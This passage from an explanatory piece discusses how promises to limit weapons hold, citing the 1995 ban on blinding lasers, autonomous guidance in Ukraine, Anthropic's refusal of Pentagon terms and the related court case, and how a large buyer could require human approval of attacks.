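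Countries are also more likely to keep a promise if they make it before they depend on what they are giving up. In 1995, members of the same UN convention banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies had experimented with such lasers but hadn't come to rely on them, and the ban has largely held. Autonomous guidance is already so useful in Ukraine that banning it would be difficult. Countries might still be able to ban weapons that choose human targets entirely by themselves, if they act before armies come to rely on those weapons.

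A supplier that keeps its promise may not change what a buyer does if the buyer can switch to another supplier. Anthropic's refusal would have had more effect if the other AI companies had insisted on the same terms. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but their employers still signed agreements with the Pentagon. Even a united refusal might have failed, because the Pentagon could have run an open-weight model on its own computers.

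A large buyer could also use this power to keep people in control. If the Pentagon refused to buy weapons that attack without human approval, suppliers would compete to build ones that require it. The Pentagon would still need a way to know that its enemies weren't gaining too much by using weapons that don't.
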